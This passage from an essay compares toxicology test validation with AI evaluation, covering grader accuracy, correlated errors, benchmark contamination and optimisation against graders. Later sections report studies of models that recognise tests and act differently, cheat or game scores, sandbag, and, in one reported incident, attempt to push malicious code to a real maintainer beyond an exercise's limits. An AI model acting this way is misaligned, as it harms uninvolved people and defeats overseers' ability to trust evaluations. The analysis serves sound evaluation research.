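These arguments justify testing in more than one laboratory, but they don't show how many are needed. The reply gives selected examples of problems and doesn't report how often ring trials find them. In six of its 11 examples, the problem appeared during transfer, so a second laboratory might have been enough. But two laboratories on the same continent would probably have missed the problem with the dishes.

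### What varies between AI laboratories

Unlike toxicologists, AI developers can share the test itself as code. This removes some, but not all, of the variation between teams. The assessments in the next table are inferences from how the tools work.

| Source of variation | Example | Does sharing code remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | The model answers the same question differently each time | No, but repeated runs can measure it |
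| Prompts | One team adds "think step by step" | Yes |
| Tool set-up | One team lets the model search the web | Mostly, though the web itself changes |
| Time and compute | One team stops the model after 20 steps and the other after 200 | Yes for a limit on steps, not for a time limit on servers of different speeds |
| Grader version | The supplier replaces the model used as a grader | Only if both teams can run the same saved version |
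| Silent model updates | The developer changes the system under test without changing its name | No, unless the developer keeps a fixed copy available |

The last two rows resemble the problem with the MCF-7 cells, since two teams can use models that have the same name but behave differently. Each team can detect a change in the grader by rescoring old replies. To detect a change in the system under test, they can ask it the same few questions at the start of every session, just as toxicologists include a known hormone in each run.

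### Why running the same code twice is a weak check

A second team that runs the developer's code and gets the same result shows that the code works on another computer, but any mistake in the code will affect both results equally. Suppose the pharmacy's test program keeps only the first 200 words of each reply, and the chatbot tends to give doses at the end. Everyone who runs the program will find the same low failure rate. A second team that writes its own program from the protocol will probably keep the whole reply and find more failures.

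A similar error occurred in a study of hacking by AI agents. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target* (Erdem, 2026) ran four older models 100 times each against the same practice server. Erdem intended to give all four the same sampling setting, which controls how random a model's output is, but the code left it out for one company's model, which ran at a much more random default. Running the code again would have repeated the mistake. A team working from a written plan that specified one setting for all four models would probably have avoided it, and might have obtained different results.

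An overload of the same model's service also cut short 39 of its 100 runs. An early draft counted the failed requests as refusals on safety grounds. Erdem found both errors by checking the code and the logs, so a careful audit can sometimes catch errors without a second team repeating the experiment.

If two independently built tests disagree, the teams need to exchange code to find out why, because the disagreement doesn't show which test is wrong. They should do this only after building their tests separately and comparing the results, or the second team may copy the first team's mistakes. Building a test twice is expensive, so developers might reserve it for evaluations that decide whether to release a model.

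### Joint testing by government institutes

The nearest thing to a ring trial in AI is a series of joint exercises by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In a November 2024 pilot, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The tests covered general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether the model invented facts when it was supposed to rely on a given text.

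Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025, with participants from Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They tested two open models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Both automated graders and people judged the replies. The models' safeguards and the automated graders both worked better in some languages than in others. The participants concluded that they needed translations suited to each culture, better-tested instructions for the graders and clearer guidelines for the human judges.

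The third exercise, published in July 2025, dealt with AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on cybersecurity. The participants concentrated more on problems of method than on the models' scores.

These exercises resemble the early stages of a validation, when laboratories try out a protocol and improve it. To turn the language tests into a ring trial, the organisers would need to have at least two teams test each language independently and set a target for agreement beforehand. Otherwise, a difference between French and Telugu might come from the model, the translation or the people judging the replies.

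### When the system under test varies too

The laboratories in a ring trial all test the same chemical, which does not change during the study. If their results differ, the cause is either the test or how a laboratory carried it out. An AI system can behave differently each time it is run, so two laboratories may get different results even if neither has made a mistake.

One of Erdem's models fully succeeded in 56 of its 100 runs. If two laboratories each ran that model once, one would report success and the other failure about 49% of the time. This disagreement would be a useful finding about the model, because a defender needs to know that an attack that failed once may well succeed on the next attempt.

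Leading models are inconsistent even on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated runs and variants.

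Much of this drop is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But the lower figure is the relevant one for a company that wants to run a task thousands of times without supervision. The same five models solved every group at least once, so they failed because they were inconsistent, not because they completely lacked the ability. The figures probably exaggerate how inconsistent these models are in everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues chose starting questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

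A validator can separate the sources of variation by repeating one part of the test at a time. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of how household robots should behave around people, rescored 273 recorded episodes with its grader and got the same outcome every time. The grader therefore probably changes its verdict in no more than about 1% of episodes. The benchmark also uses a simulated resident, whose reactions are mostly scripted but sometimes improvised. The improvised replies changed the outcome in only 6 of 1,500 episodes. So if a robot passes an episode on one run and fails it on the next, the more likely cause is the model controlling the robot.

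The validator can then calculate how much disagreement to expect between laboratories. Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives forbidden advice in 5% of its replies, and two teams each check 500 replies. In 95% of such comparisons, the two results will differ by no more than about 2.7 percentage points through chance alone. If one team reports 4% and the other 6%, they have no reason to suspect each other's methods, but if they report 4% and 10%, they should look for a difference in procedure or a change in the chatbot.

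A developer can make a chatbot test look more repeatable by choosing the least random sampling setting. This helps find errors in the test program. But if customers use the chatbot at a more random setting, the results will not show how often it fails for them, or how often it gives both safe and dangerous answers to the same question.

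## Where a validated result stops applying

When laboratories agree in a ring trial, they show that a test is repeatable on the chemicals the organisers sent them, but a company may want to test something quite different. The accuracy figures from the validation apply only within the test's applicability domain, the range of items for which validators have shown that it works.

### How surfactants entered an OECD guideline

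The OECD guideline *Test No. 467* contains several "defined approaches", which are fixed combinations of tests for predicting eye damage without rabbits. The first two, accepted in 2022, were only for liquids that are not surfactants. A third, for solids, followed in 2024.

Surfactants, such as the cleaning agents in shampoo, can push into cell membranes and break them open because one end of the molecule mixes with water and the other with fat. The existing approaches could not assess surfactants, so the developers modified the method and collected new evidence. The OECD added surfactants to the guideline in June 2025, as Slankster-Schmierer (2025) reports in *OECD Releases 2025 Test Guideline Programme Updates*.

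In the new approach described in the OECD's *Supporting Document on Defined Approach for Surfactants for Serious Eye Damage* (2025), a laboratory first puts the surfactant on a model of the human cornea. If enough of the tissue survives (more than 60% for a liquid), the surfactant needs no hazard label. Otherwise, the laboratory exposes a layer of corneal cells to a 0.5% solution for five minutes. The surfactant counts as causing serious eye damage if 20% or fewer of the cells survive, and as an irritant if more do.

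The OECD judged the approach by minimum values that its experts had already agreed for other liquids.

| Rabbit result | Reference items | Classified correctly | Minimum required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious damage | 23 | 91.3% | 75% |
| Irritation | 10 | 70% | 50% |
| No label needed | 17 | 76% | 70% |

The approach did not classify any harmful surfactant as harmless. It failed one criterion, which allowed at most 5% of harmless items to be classified as seriously damaging. It made this error on one of the 17 harmless items, or 5.9%, but the OECD still accepted the approach. With only 17 items, a single such error was enough to exceed the limit.

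The percentages in the table are probably somewhat optimistic, because the developers had used 32 of the 50 items to build the approach. The 50 items also covered only 33 different surfactants, some of them tested at several dilutions. The approach classed seven of the ten irritants correctly, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The OECD asked regulators and companies for more irritant surfactants with reliable rabbit data and found only one. It therefore advises caution when the approach classes a surfactant as an irritant, especially an undiluted one, because all ten reference irritants were dilutions.

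The OECD distinguishes technical limits, where the laboratory can't run the test on a substance, from limits in predictivity, where the test gives an unreliable result. Limits in predictivity are more dangerous because users can't detect them from the result.

### The embryonic stem cell test

The embryonic stem cell test shows what can happen when validators define a test's domain too broadly. It uses mouse stem cells that develop into beating heart muscle in a dish. The laboratory measures how much of a chemical it takes to halve this development, and to halve the growth of the stem cells and of ordinary mouse cells. A prediction model then classes the chemical as harmless, weakly toxic or strongly toxic to embryos.

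ECVAM's scientific committee endorsed the test in October 2001. According to ECVAM's *The Use of Scientifically-Validated In Vitro Tests for Embryotoxicity* (2002), four laboratories tested 14 coded chemicals in the main phase, after six in a preliminary phase. The test was 78% accurate, compared with 33% for guessing among three classes. The study's managers had defined 65% as sufficient and 75% as good. The committee described the test as "applicable to testing a diverse group of chemicals" but warned that it could not replace animal studies of reproductive toxicity as a whole.

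Researchers later tried the embryonic stem cell test on 13 new chemicals, and it classified two (15%) correctly (Riebeling, Pirow and colleagues, 2011, *The Embryonic Stem Cell Test as Tool to Assess Structure-Dependent Teratogenicity*).

The small number of chemicals explains only part of the drop. Eleven correct out of 14 is about 79%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 95%. But even a test with 49% accuracy, the low end of that interval, would have only about a 1% chance of getting two or fewer of 13 right.

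Some of the apparent errors may come from the reference classifications. Riebeling and colleagues note that experts in the two studies used different rules to classify chemicals from animal data. The classes were also somewhat arbitrary. Smirnova, Kleinstreuer and colleagues (2018), in *3S*, explain that a chemical counted as weakly toxic if it harmed embryos in one species and strongly toxic if it harmed them in two or more. Testing a chemical on another species could therefore change its class.

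AI developers could make the same mistake if a second panel of pharmacists labelled replies by different rules from the first. They therefore need to keep the first panel's rules or have the old replies relabelled under the new ones.

The test worked better in a narrower domain. Riebeling and colleagues tried it on six close chemical relatives of valproic acid, an epilepsy drug that can cause birth defects, and found that it could distinguish the more harmful ones from the less harmful. Riebeling, Fischer and colleagues later noted in *Classification of reproductive toxicants with diverse mechanisms* (2015) that recent studies had called for a better definition of the test's domain. According to Smirnova and colleagues, no regulator had accepted the test as a replacement by 2018. *Embryonic Stem Cell Test*, an entry in the Joint Research Centre's collection of protocols, describes it as unsuitable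 for regulatory use on its own but possibly useful as part of a wider strategy.

### An applicability domain for a grader

A statement of domain for the pharmacy's grader could look like the next table. The entries are invented, and the choice of properties is inferred from toxicology.

| Property | What the validator checked | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|
| Language | English and French | Polish, or a message that mixes two languages |
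| Length | Conversations of up to six messages | A conversation of 40 messages that reveals a dose in stages |
| Tool use | Written replies only | The chatbot puts a dose in the customer's calendar |
| Subject | Medicines for adults | Medicines for children or pets |
| Models | Two named releases of the chatbot | The next release |

The maximum transcript length a grader can process is a technical limit, and the developer will notice when a transcript exceeds it. But if the grader gives a Polish reply a score of 1, that score looks exactly like a 1 given to an English reply.

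Validators need to check each property separately. The overall error rate in Said and Sani's study, for example, covers English and Hausa together, so it can't show whether the grader was worse in Hausa. In their joint exercise, the government institutes found that graders worked better in some languages than in others.

A grader's measured accuracy can fall sharply when the subject matter changes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two answers and compared their choices with reference labels. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 matched the labels 92% of the time on average on RewardBench, a general dataset, but only 71% of the time on PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset. Three Gemini models fell from 87% to 65%, while five small open models scored about 65% on both. A developer who had chosen an expensive grader for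 its RewardBench score would have gained little over a small open model on the safety questions. Some of the drop may reflect less reliable labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, which a validator could check by having experts relabel a sample.

Accuracy can change even when the task stays the same. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right on 68% of sentence pairs from one collection and 84% of pairs from another. It was the most accurate of the nine models on the second collection, but Qwen3-32B was the most accurate on the first. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people, so Claude's accuracy may have been lower on the first collection because people disagreed about more of its pairs. Even so, a developer who had validated Claude only on the second collection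 would have overestimated its accuracy on the first.

### Admitting similar tests with a fixed list

Repeating a full validation for every similar test would be wasteful, so toxicologists write performance standards. These specify the reference chemicals, the essential features a similar test must share with the original, and the accuracy and repeatability it must reach.

A guideline that includes several equivalent models can still be used if a supplier withdraws one. In 2025, the OECD removed the EpiSkin model from its guidelines on skin corrosion and irritation because it was no longer on sale, according to Slankster-Schmierer. A developer whose grader depends on one company's language model likewise needs equivalent models to fall back on.

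The OECD's *Guidance Document on the Validation and International Acceptance* allows for applying its principles to tests that are not based on biology. For a new version of a grader, the list would consist of stored transcripts with agreed labels. It would need

- clear and borderline failures from every part of the stated domain;
- harmless replies that look suspicious;
- failures that the old version missed, and harmless replies that it wrongly flagged;
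- some transcripts that the developer has never published, in case the others have entered a model's training data.

Suppose the new version of the grader has to catch at least 85% of the faulty replies on the list. If the list were short, too many bad graders would pass.

| Faulty replies on the list | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 90% | Chance of passing if true sensitivity is 75% |
|---|---|---|
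| 20 | 87% | 23% |
| 40 | 90% | 10% |
| 100 | 96% | 1% |

Toxicologists can justify short lists partly because similar tests share a known mechanism. Two releases of a language model may work differently despite sharing a name, so the list has to be longer. The developer should also set a minimum detection rate for each kind of failure, because a grader that catches 95 of 100 failures may have missed all five that involve children.

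Choosing questions well can reduce the number needed. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) ran 192 language models on more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. They used a statistical method from educational testing to find the questions that best distinguish between models. With 75 questions, they could closely estimate each model's standing on three broad traits, such as how strictly it refuses requests.

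A short test can miss large differences in behaviour. Among the 8,911 pairs of models Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared, 41 were too similar in overall ability for a 40-question test to separate. The models in those pairs still gave different results on a median of 1,052 questions. The researchers also warn that future models will need their own calibration, so a list that works well for today's graders may not work for later ones.

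The list contains only replies from older chatbots, so the developer can't use it to extend the domain to a new one. In toxicology, a new skin model is a new version of the test, while a surfactant is a new kind of item to be tested. A new chatbot is more like the surfactant, so pharmacists have to label some of its replies before the developer extends the domain to cover it.

### When to compare the grader with people again

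Scheduled reviews are no substitute for monitoring changes, because a supplier may replace a model the day after a validation ends. Toxicologists' practice suggests several triggers for new validation work, though the details here are inferences.

- **The grader changes.** A new model version, prompt, threshold or rule for combining runs means running the whole list again. If the grader falls below the minimum for any kind of failure, the developer repeats the full validation.
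- **The system under test changes.** People label a random sample of the new model's replies, plus some failures that they have deliberately provoked.
- **Use moves outside the domain.** The pharmacy opens in Poland, or the chatbot gains access to customers' calendars.
- **Someone finds a serious miss.** The developer searches for similar cases and adds them to the list.
- **A year passes without any of these.** Customers' questions may have changed gradually.

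Rescoring old replies can reveal changes to the grader that a supplier hasn't announced. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested a similar method on models under evaluation, comparing a model's current answers with its earlier answers to the same questions. The method detected 94% to 97% of the runs in which the model had deliberately done worse across the board or in which someone had replaced the model but kept its name.

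Tracking how often the grader flags replies is cheaper but much less sensitive. The grader in the earlier example flagged 585 of 10,000 replies, 90 of them correctly. If the chatbot's style changed and the grader began to miss half of the failures it used to catch, the share of flagged replies would fall from 5.85% to 5.4%. The developer would probably not notice, because the share could easily change by up to about 0.65 percentage points by chance between two months with 10,000 replies each.

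### Why three graders may be little better than one

Some developers try to make grading more reliable by letting several models vote. If three graders each err 15% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong when exactly two err or all three do:

3 × 0.15² × 0.85 + 0.15³ = 6.1%.

If the three graders always err on the same items, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, and the developer gains no accuracy from the two extra graders.

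Measured results are often closer to the second case. On RewardBench, the errors of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56. According to Hossain and colleagues, the models erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The middle column of the next table is calculated as if each model had the average accuracy of the three.

| Set of questions | Average model | Majority, if errors were independent | Majority, as measured |
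|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92% | 98% | 93% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 71% | 80% | 68% |

On the safety questions, voting did slightly worse than the average member of the panel.

Using leading models from different companies did not make their errors more varied. The correlation between their errors was 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among the Gemini models. The correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07, so a mixed panel had much more varied errors. But the small models were wrong more often. A panel of six leading and five small models scored 91.5% on RewardBench, below the 93.3% of the three leading models. On the safety questions, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3%.

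Larger panels have the same problem. The formula for related reference models also applies to related graders. The nine models in Kohli's study came from seven families, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.39 on the first collection of sentences. They were therefore worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of similar models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% if its members had made independent errors. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong in about one case in eleven.

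Kohli's sentences may exaggerate the problem because many are ambiguous. When nine models disagree with a narrow human majority, they may have chosen a reasonable reading. The study also used older models, including GPT-4o. However, Hossain and colleagues found strongly shared errors in newer models on a different task.

Counting every vote as separate evidence can also mislead a developer who is comparing two systems. Hossain and colleagues had ten graders judge sets of 100 pairs of answers. For one category of questions, they found a statistically significant difference in 79% of the sets when they treated the 1,000 votes in each set as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair of answers as a single observation.

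The same pattern appears in cell tests. Two models of the human cornea each wrongly flagged about a quarter of the harmless surfactants. If those errors had been independent, the models would have disagreed on about six of the 15 or more harmless surfactants tested on both. According to the OECD, they disagreed on only one of 43 surfactants of all kinds. A second cornea model can therefore confirm that the first laboratory ran its test properly, but it can rarely correct the first model's mistakes.

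The OECD's approach for surfactants instead combines tests that serve different purposes. The pharmacy could do the same by pairing its language model with a simple program that flags any reply with a medicine's name near a number. The program would raise many false alarms, but it might catch an exact dose that every language model had passed because the reply sounded responsible. The validator would have to test the combination as a whole, since the two accuracy figures alone can't show how often both miss the same reply.

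### Can anyone draw a domain for a general-purpose system?

Critics could object that an applicability domain makes no sense for a general-purpose AI system, because nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot to do. AI researchers also have no agreed way to measure whether two conversations are similar enough for a grader to treat them alike, whereas chemists can describe a substance by its structure and solubility.

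When OECD experts discussed in 2020 how chemicals damage the eye, they concluded that the mechanism was unknowable for most chemicals and that most would fall into several chemical classes. They still produced usable applicability domains based on properties that a laboratory can easily check, such as whether a substance is a liquid, a solid or a surfactant. An AI developer can likewise check a conversation's language and length and whether the chatbot used a tool. Subject matter is harder to check, because a program that sorts conversations by subject will make mistakes of its own.

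The domain is also a property of the grader, so the developer doesn't have to list every use of the chatbot. It only has to say where it has checked the grader and treat everything else as unmeasured. Suppose the pharmacy's domain covers 70% of replies, and 1% of those are faulty. A developer who ignored the domain would report the grader's results for all replies, including the 30% where the grader hasn't been checked. With no information about that 30%, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.7% to 30.7%. If pharmacists then label a random 300 of those replies and find 12 faulty ones, the estimate for that group is 4%, and the overall estimate is 1.9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.3% to 2.8%.

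The objection is stronger for deliberate misuse. A random sample shows how often ordinary customers get bad advice, but an attacker can choose a language or format because the grader doesn't work there. A developer that defines the domain narrowly knows about some of these gaps and can block some of them, for example by having the chatbot decline to discuss medicines in languages nobody has checked. It can't do this for a kind of attack nobody has thought of, so a grader's good results within its domain are weak evidence that a system is safe against someone looking for gaps.

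## When the system under test is trained on the test or recognises it

A laboratory can store a chemical for ten years, test it again and expect the same result, because being tested does not change the chemical. An AI developer, however, can train a system on the test's questions, or try hundreds of versions and keep the one with the best score. The system may also recognise the test and behave differently from how it behaves in use. In each case, the proxy can become less accurate after validation even though nobody has altered it.

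### How far chemicals raise the same problem

Chemical companies also use test results to choose and redesign molecules. Suppose a company has 200 candidate ingredients, half of which cause skin allergies, and a test that detects 90% of sensitisers and clears 80% of harmless chemicals. The company would keep 90 ingredients: 80 harmless ones and the ten sensitisers that the test missed. If its chemists then alter the rejected molecules until they pass, they may remove the hazard or only the property that the test measures. For example, the OECD's "2 out of 3" approach to skin allergy doesn't cover how the body breaks a chemical down, so it might clear a molecule that becomes harmful only once it is broken down. A test may therefore be less sensitive for molecules designed with its help than for the existing chemicals used to validate it.

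The parallel has limits. A developer can adjust an AI system after every one of many thousands of scored answers, while a company has to make and test each new molecule. An AI system may also detect that it is being tested, which a molecule can't do.

### Test content in the training data

Developers train language models on large amounts of text from the internet, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. AI researchers call this contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the tasks it was not trained on, but it was trained on 30% of the benchmark and solves all of that part from memory. It will score 72%. A better model that was trained on none of the benchmark and solves 65% of it will rank below the first.

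SWE-bench Verified, the programming benchmark in METR's study of software maintainers, takes its problems from public projects, so the original solutions are public too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* concludes that, because of contamination and design flaws, the benchmark no longer meaningfully measured programming ability. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. On its 731 public tasks, the best models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the tasks, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew the recommendation.

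The audit also gives a reason to doubt the 80.3%. Software engineers marked 34.1% of the tasks as broken. For 9.4% of the benchmark, their most common complaint was that the tests were too weak, which makes a task easier to pass. The other 24.7% mostly had faults that make a task harder, such as tests that require details missing from the instructions. If no model could pass those tasks honestly, the highest honest score would be about 75%. A model could exceed that by guessing the missing details or remembering the published solution, and some of the tasks may be passable anyway. A validator can't tell from the total score which explanation is right, but could examine the faulty tasks separately. A model that repeatedly supplies details missing from the instructions has probably seen the answers.

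Contamination can also affect a grader. If the grader was trained on the transcripts and labels that validators use, its measured sensitivity will be higher than its sensitivity on new transcripts.

### Why a proxy gets worse when developers optimise against it

A simple model shows what happens when a developer selects systems by their scores. Let

score = quality + exploitable error,

where exploitable error is anything that raises the score without making the system better, such as a confident tone that earns higher marks. If quality and error vary independently and follow normal distributions, with standard deviations σq and σe, then the share of a top scorer's advantage that is error is, on average,

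σe² / (σq² + σe²).

The best of 100 versions will score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average. The next table gives the result for three invented cases.

| σq | σe | Correlation between score and quality | Gain in score of the best of 100 | Gain in quality | Share of the gain that is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0.89 | 28.0 | 22.4 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.71 | 17.7 | 8.9 | 50% |
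| 3 | 6 | 0.45 | 16.8 | 3.4 | 80% |

A validation study that compares models from many companies will tend to resemble the top row, because those models differ widely in quality. A developer choosing among 100 versions of one model may be closer to the bottom row, where the versions are about equally good but differ in how well they suit the test. The developer could not then rely on the validation study's correlation of 0.89 to choose a version.

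Selecting models by score weakens the score as a proxy for quality, even if the variances stay the same. In the top row, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89 among all the models but only about 0.64 among the top-scoring tenth. Those models have similar scores, so error accounts for a larger share of the differences between them.

Training against a grader can do more damage than selection can. In the earlier example, the pharmacy's grader caught 90 of the 100 faulty replies in every 10,000. Suppose the pharmacy now trains the chatbot to avoid replies that the grader flags, and the grader then catches nine faulty replies in every 10,000 instead of 90. The other 81 may have become safe, or some may still contain a dose in wording that the grader misses.

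| Per 10,000 replies | Before training | After, if all 81 become safe | After, if 41 become safe and 40 are reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty replies the grader catches | 90 | 9 | 9 |
| Faulty replies it misses | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| All faulty replies | 100 | 19 | 59 |
| Grader's sensitivity | 90% | 47% | 15% |

The grader catches nine faulty replies in both cases. A developer who still assumed a sensitivity of 90% would estimate that there were ten faulty replies, when the true number was 19 or 59. Rescoring old transcripts wouldn't reveal the problem, because the grader gives them the same scores as before. The same question arises with GPT-Red, which OpenAI uses both to attack models and to train them. If its attacks succeed less often, the models could be safer in general or only against GPT-Red's kinds of attack.

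Optimisation can also produce real improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an Anthropic study from August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to look for ways to train small open models out of ten faults, including flattery, deception and giving in to jailbreaks. For each fault, the agents tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks whose test questions they never saw. For all ten faults, the best methods also improved scores on a further benchmark the researchers had kept back. When the agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over. A likely reason is that benchmarks have different exploitable errors, so it is hard to raise several scores at once without improving the model.

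The study also provides examples of selection on error. The agents' best result for each fault was the highest of about 150 scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this biases the result upwards. They classed 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts as cheating. In 26 of those, an agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance, so any gain was entirely error.

Reducing the measured faults may have made the models worse at following instructions. The researchers rejected a method only if it clearly reduced the model's general abilities, and all ten winning methods passed. Yet scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five of them. Each fall was within the margin of error, but if each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all ten would have fallen only about once in 1,000 times. The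 results weren't fully independent, because the tests used the same 200 prompts and some of the methods shared a starting model, but a real loss still seems likely.

### When a model recognises the test

Language models have become much better at recognising tests. *‘I think you’re testing me’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often did so. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that by June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models within a few months.

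Recognition makes it hard to interpret the results of an investigation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, AISI gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. The model tried to get malicious code into a software project maintained by a real person with no connection to the exercise. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations.

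AISI then built 100 simulated exercises to find out how common this behaviour was. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Two later Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of whether it would stay within its limits, in only 2% of runs. The newer models raised it much more often, so AISI could not tell how much of the fall came from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

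Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 10% of tests, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 18%. If its successor recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 2%, though the successor behaves no better in use. A ring trial would not expose the error, because every laboratory would get about 2%.

Two tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. When OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra, it reported a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. In AISI's exercises, Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs and Sol in 7%. The tasks differed, so both results may be correct. Astra may also have acted differently because it recognised AISI's test. Its written reasoning described the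 results of its actions as fabricated in 89% of AISI's runs, and it might have been more careful with real people. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI revised it to explain which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and to add that finding no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

Recognising a test doesn't always make a model look safer. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions shifting them in opposite directions.

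A small experiment seems at first to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempted models to cheat, telling them the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the line added, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while the older Fable 5.1 went only from 57% to 53%. The line may have had this effect because it hinted at what the benchmark measured. peralice calls the result tentative, and it comes from a single task, but it suggests that a correction for test recognition worked out on one model may be wrong for the next.

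Models can also mistake reality for a test. During the original incident, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues reran the situation with a simulated internet and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real. With all 16, the model usually acknowledged, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, but it continued the attack in every run. A benchmark based on asking models whether such an attack was acceptable would therefore have poorly predicted this model's behaviour. AISI recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence even if the model has said the situation is simulated.

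Validators can't solve the problem by discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test, because a model may be aware of an evaluation without saying so, as Anthropic notes in a post about its own automated audits.

### Graders related to the model they grade

Developers often grade a model with another model from the same company, and the two may have learned the same mistakes. If both wrongly treat a prescription medicine as over-the-counter, the model being tested will recommend a dose and the grader will pass it. A grader may also give higher marks to writing that resembles its own, whether or not the content is right.

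The grader studies described earlier don't settle whether graders favour their own family's style. Said and Sani's check for this favouritism was too small to detect it. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that choosing a grader from another company may do little to reduce shared mistakes, which are a separate problem from favouritism.

A validator can measure favouritism by having two companies' graders score replies from both companies' models and having people label a sample of those replies. The figures in this table are invented.

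| Share of replies passed | Company A's model | Company B's model | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A's grader | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| Company B's grader | 84% | 86% | −2 points |
| People | 85% | 81% | 4 points |

Each grader shifts the comparison by six points towards its own company's model. Without the human labels, the validator would know that the graders disagreed but not which was biased.

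Favouritism can also enter indirectly. In the Anthropic study, Claude agents designed the training methods, and another Claude model judged some of the results. The models under test came from other companies, and the agents were not allowed to train them on text written by Claude, which reduces the risk. Agents may still prefer methods that produce answers a related judge rewards, and Chen and colleagues did not measure this.

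### What the remedies leave uncovered

**Sealed tests.** If only the validator has the questions, they are unlikely to enter a model's training data. But a developer who submits 150 versions and receives 150 scores can still pick a version whose high score is partly measurement error, without seeing the questions. Outsiders can't check a sealed test for the kind of faults OpenAI found in SWE-Bench Pro, so someone independent needs access to it.

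Keeping a test private doesn't prevent a model from recognising it either. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own work as real use or as a test. For every kind of traditional test, including two private ones, it classified at least 98.9% of the records as tests. Its written reasoning suggested that it relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions.

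**A second test that nobody optimises against**

Besides the benchmark they had kept back, Chen and colleagues used Petri, a tool in which one language model invents scenarios, converses with the model under test and scores its behaviour. They used the benchmark to choose among the leading methods, so its score was no longer independent of that choice, but they didn't use Petri to choose anything. Models trained with the selected methods still did better than the untrained models in almost every Petri comparison, which is good evidence that the improvements were real.

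A second test is informative only to the extent that its errors differ from the first test's. In the bottom row of the selection table, the best version gained 16.8 points in score but only 3.4 in quality. A second test with independent errors would show a gain of about 3.4 points. If its errors were equally large but had a correlation of 0.5 with the first test's, it would show a gain of about 10 points, roughly three times the real improvement. Two tests that use similar language models as judges could easily have correlated errors.

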